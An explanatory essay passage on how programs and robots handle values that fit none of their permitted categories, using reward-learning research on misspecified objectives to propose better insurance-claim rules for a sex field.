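Estimating the chance of a new value from the number of values seen only once could work well for diagnoses or write-in answers, where new values keep appearing. It fails for a compulsory M-or-F field because clerks have already recorded people who fit neither category as M or F. Both values appear thousands of times and no value appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new value is zero.

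### Allowing for "none of these"

Berk's theorem shows that a program comparing only the permitted values can become nearly certain of one that fits badly. Research on robots has produced a practical defence against this. In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour, usually by choosing among objectives its designers have listed.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. The robot's objectives include distance to the table but not distance to people. The push also happens to move the cup slightly nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants it lower.

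Bobu and colleagues had the robot ask how efficient the push was. If she had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about, then scores the real push:

`score = k / (2 × (effort used − least effort needed))`

Effort here is the squared size of the push, and *k* is seven, the number of directions in which the arm can move. If she used 10 units of effort and 9.5 would have been enough, the score is 7. If 3 would have been enough, the score is 0.5, and the push was probably about something else. The lower the score, the less the robot changes its objective.

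Twelve people tried this cautious robot and an ordinary one. The two did equally well when people corrected something on the robot's list. When people corrected something that wasn't on the list, the cautious robot made significantly smaller mistakes, and participants noticed less unwanted learning. They did not rate it better at completing the task, which makes sense because it still didn't know what they wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same limitation.

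An insurer could use the idea when a file lists a person's sex as M but also records a past childbirth and a prescription for testosterone. Neither "M, so no cervix" nor "a typing mistake for F" explains all three entries well. A program with a "none of these" hypothesis would leave the M unchanged and request clarification. Setting the score at which it chooses "none of these" would require examples of real misfits. Bobu and colleagues got theirs by telling people what to correct, but an insurer would have to find them through reviews.

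*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines a related mistake, being wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the error is obvious, and the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour. The error is harder to detect when the choice looks normal.

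Forms often make people choose among options that don't fit them. Suppose a clinic has 490 men, 490 women and 20 non-binary patients, and its form offers only M and F. If the non-binary patients split evenly, 10 of the 500 people under M are non-binary. A program that combines these records with those of another clinic, whose form has a third option, may treat every M as a choice made over that option. It would then assign a 100% probability to all 500 being men. Keeping a copy of the form with each answer prevents this mistake.

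Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of the mistake in small grid worlds and found that most did little harm. They also proved that, under certain symmetrical conditions, the good and bad effects cancel out on average. The worst version led the robot to infer nearly the opposite of the truth. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed that people had fewer options than they did, and underconfident when it assumed too many.

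Recent systems go on to ask questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot watches several demonstrations of a task and infers that the person probably cares about the features that hardly vary between them. When a feature varies widely, the robot can't tell whether it matters to the person, so it explains its uncertainty in plain language and asks for another demonstration. This recovered people's aims better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the extra demonstration with a choice between two options, which is less work for the person. Both methods resolve uncertainty about features the robot can already measure, so an insurer's program could not use them to ask about a cervix if its designers had never included that concept.

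Like predictive checks, all these methods miss the transgender man whose documents and prescriptions point to M.

### Recording what the decision depends on

For him, the remedy is to stop using the sex field. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally identify the feature missing from its list and add it. In the screening example, people already know which feature that is. The rule becomes:

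`if cervix = present, then pay`

`if cervix = absent or blank, then review`

Like a screening reminder based on an organ inventory, this rule doesn't require information about anyone's gender. It still catches a cervical screening code that a clerk typed by mistake on the bill of a man without a cervix.

The second line could deny the claim when the entry is "absent", but only if such claims pass the test from Chow's rule. If more than 3 per cent of them are valid, perhaps because the entries are wrong, reviewing them is cheaper than denying them. A correct "absent" entry also stays correct, whereas a "present" entry becomes wrong if a surgeon removes the organ.

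The new field will be blank for most patients at first, as the gender identity field was at Rush, but reviewers can fill it in by recording whether each patient has the organ. If the insurer reviews 1,000 conflicting claims in the first year, it spends 30,000. If half of the next year's conflicting claims come from the same patients, the second year costs about 15,000. Those patients also don't have to wait or explain themselves again. An override code has to be added to every claim.

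The insurer would lose little protection against fraud by checking for an organ instead of an M or F. A dishonest clinic could tick "present" for anyone, but it can already change an M to an F, or invent screening claims for members with an F, which the old edit never stops. The insurer could gain some protection by taking the entry from the patient or earlier surgical records rather than the billing clinic. The stronger objection is privacy, because a list of a person's organs reveals more than an M does. An insurer should hold only the entries its rules use, and hide them from staff who don't need them.

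For some decisions, no better fact can replace the category. The law makes citizenship a condition for voting in federal elections, so an election office can't substitute another field and must check carefully before it cancels a registration. An auditor looking for racial discrimination needs to know customers' race, or at least how the company perceived it. In other cases a better fact exists but costs more to obtain, as with a direct measurement of kidney function. Chow's rule suggests paying for the measurement when the cheaper estimate is so close to a threshold that the risk of a mistake outweighs the expense.
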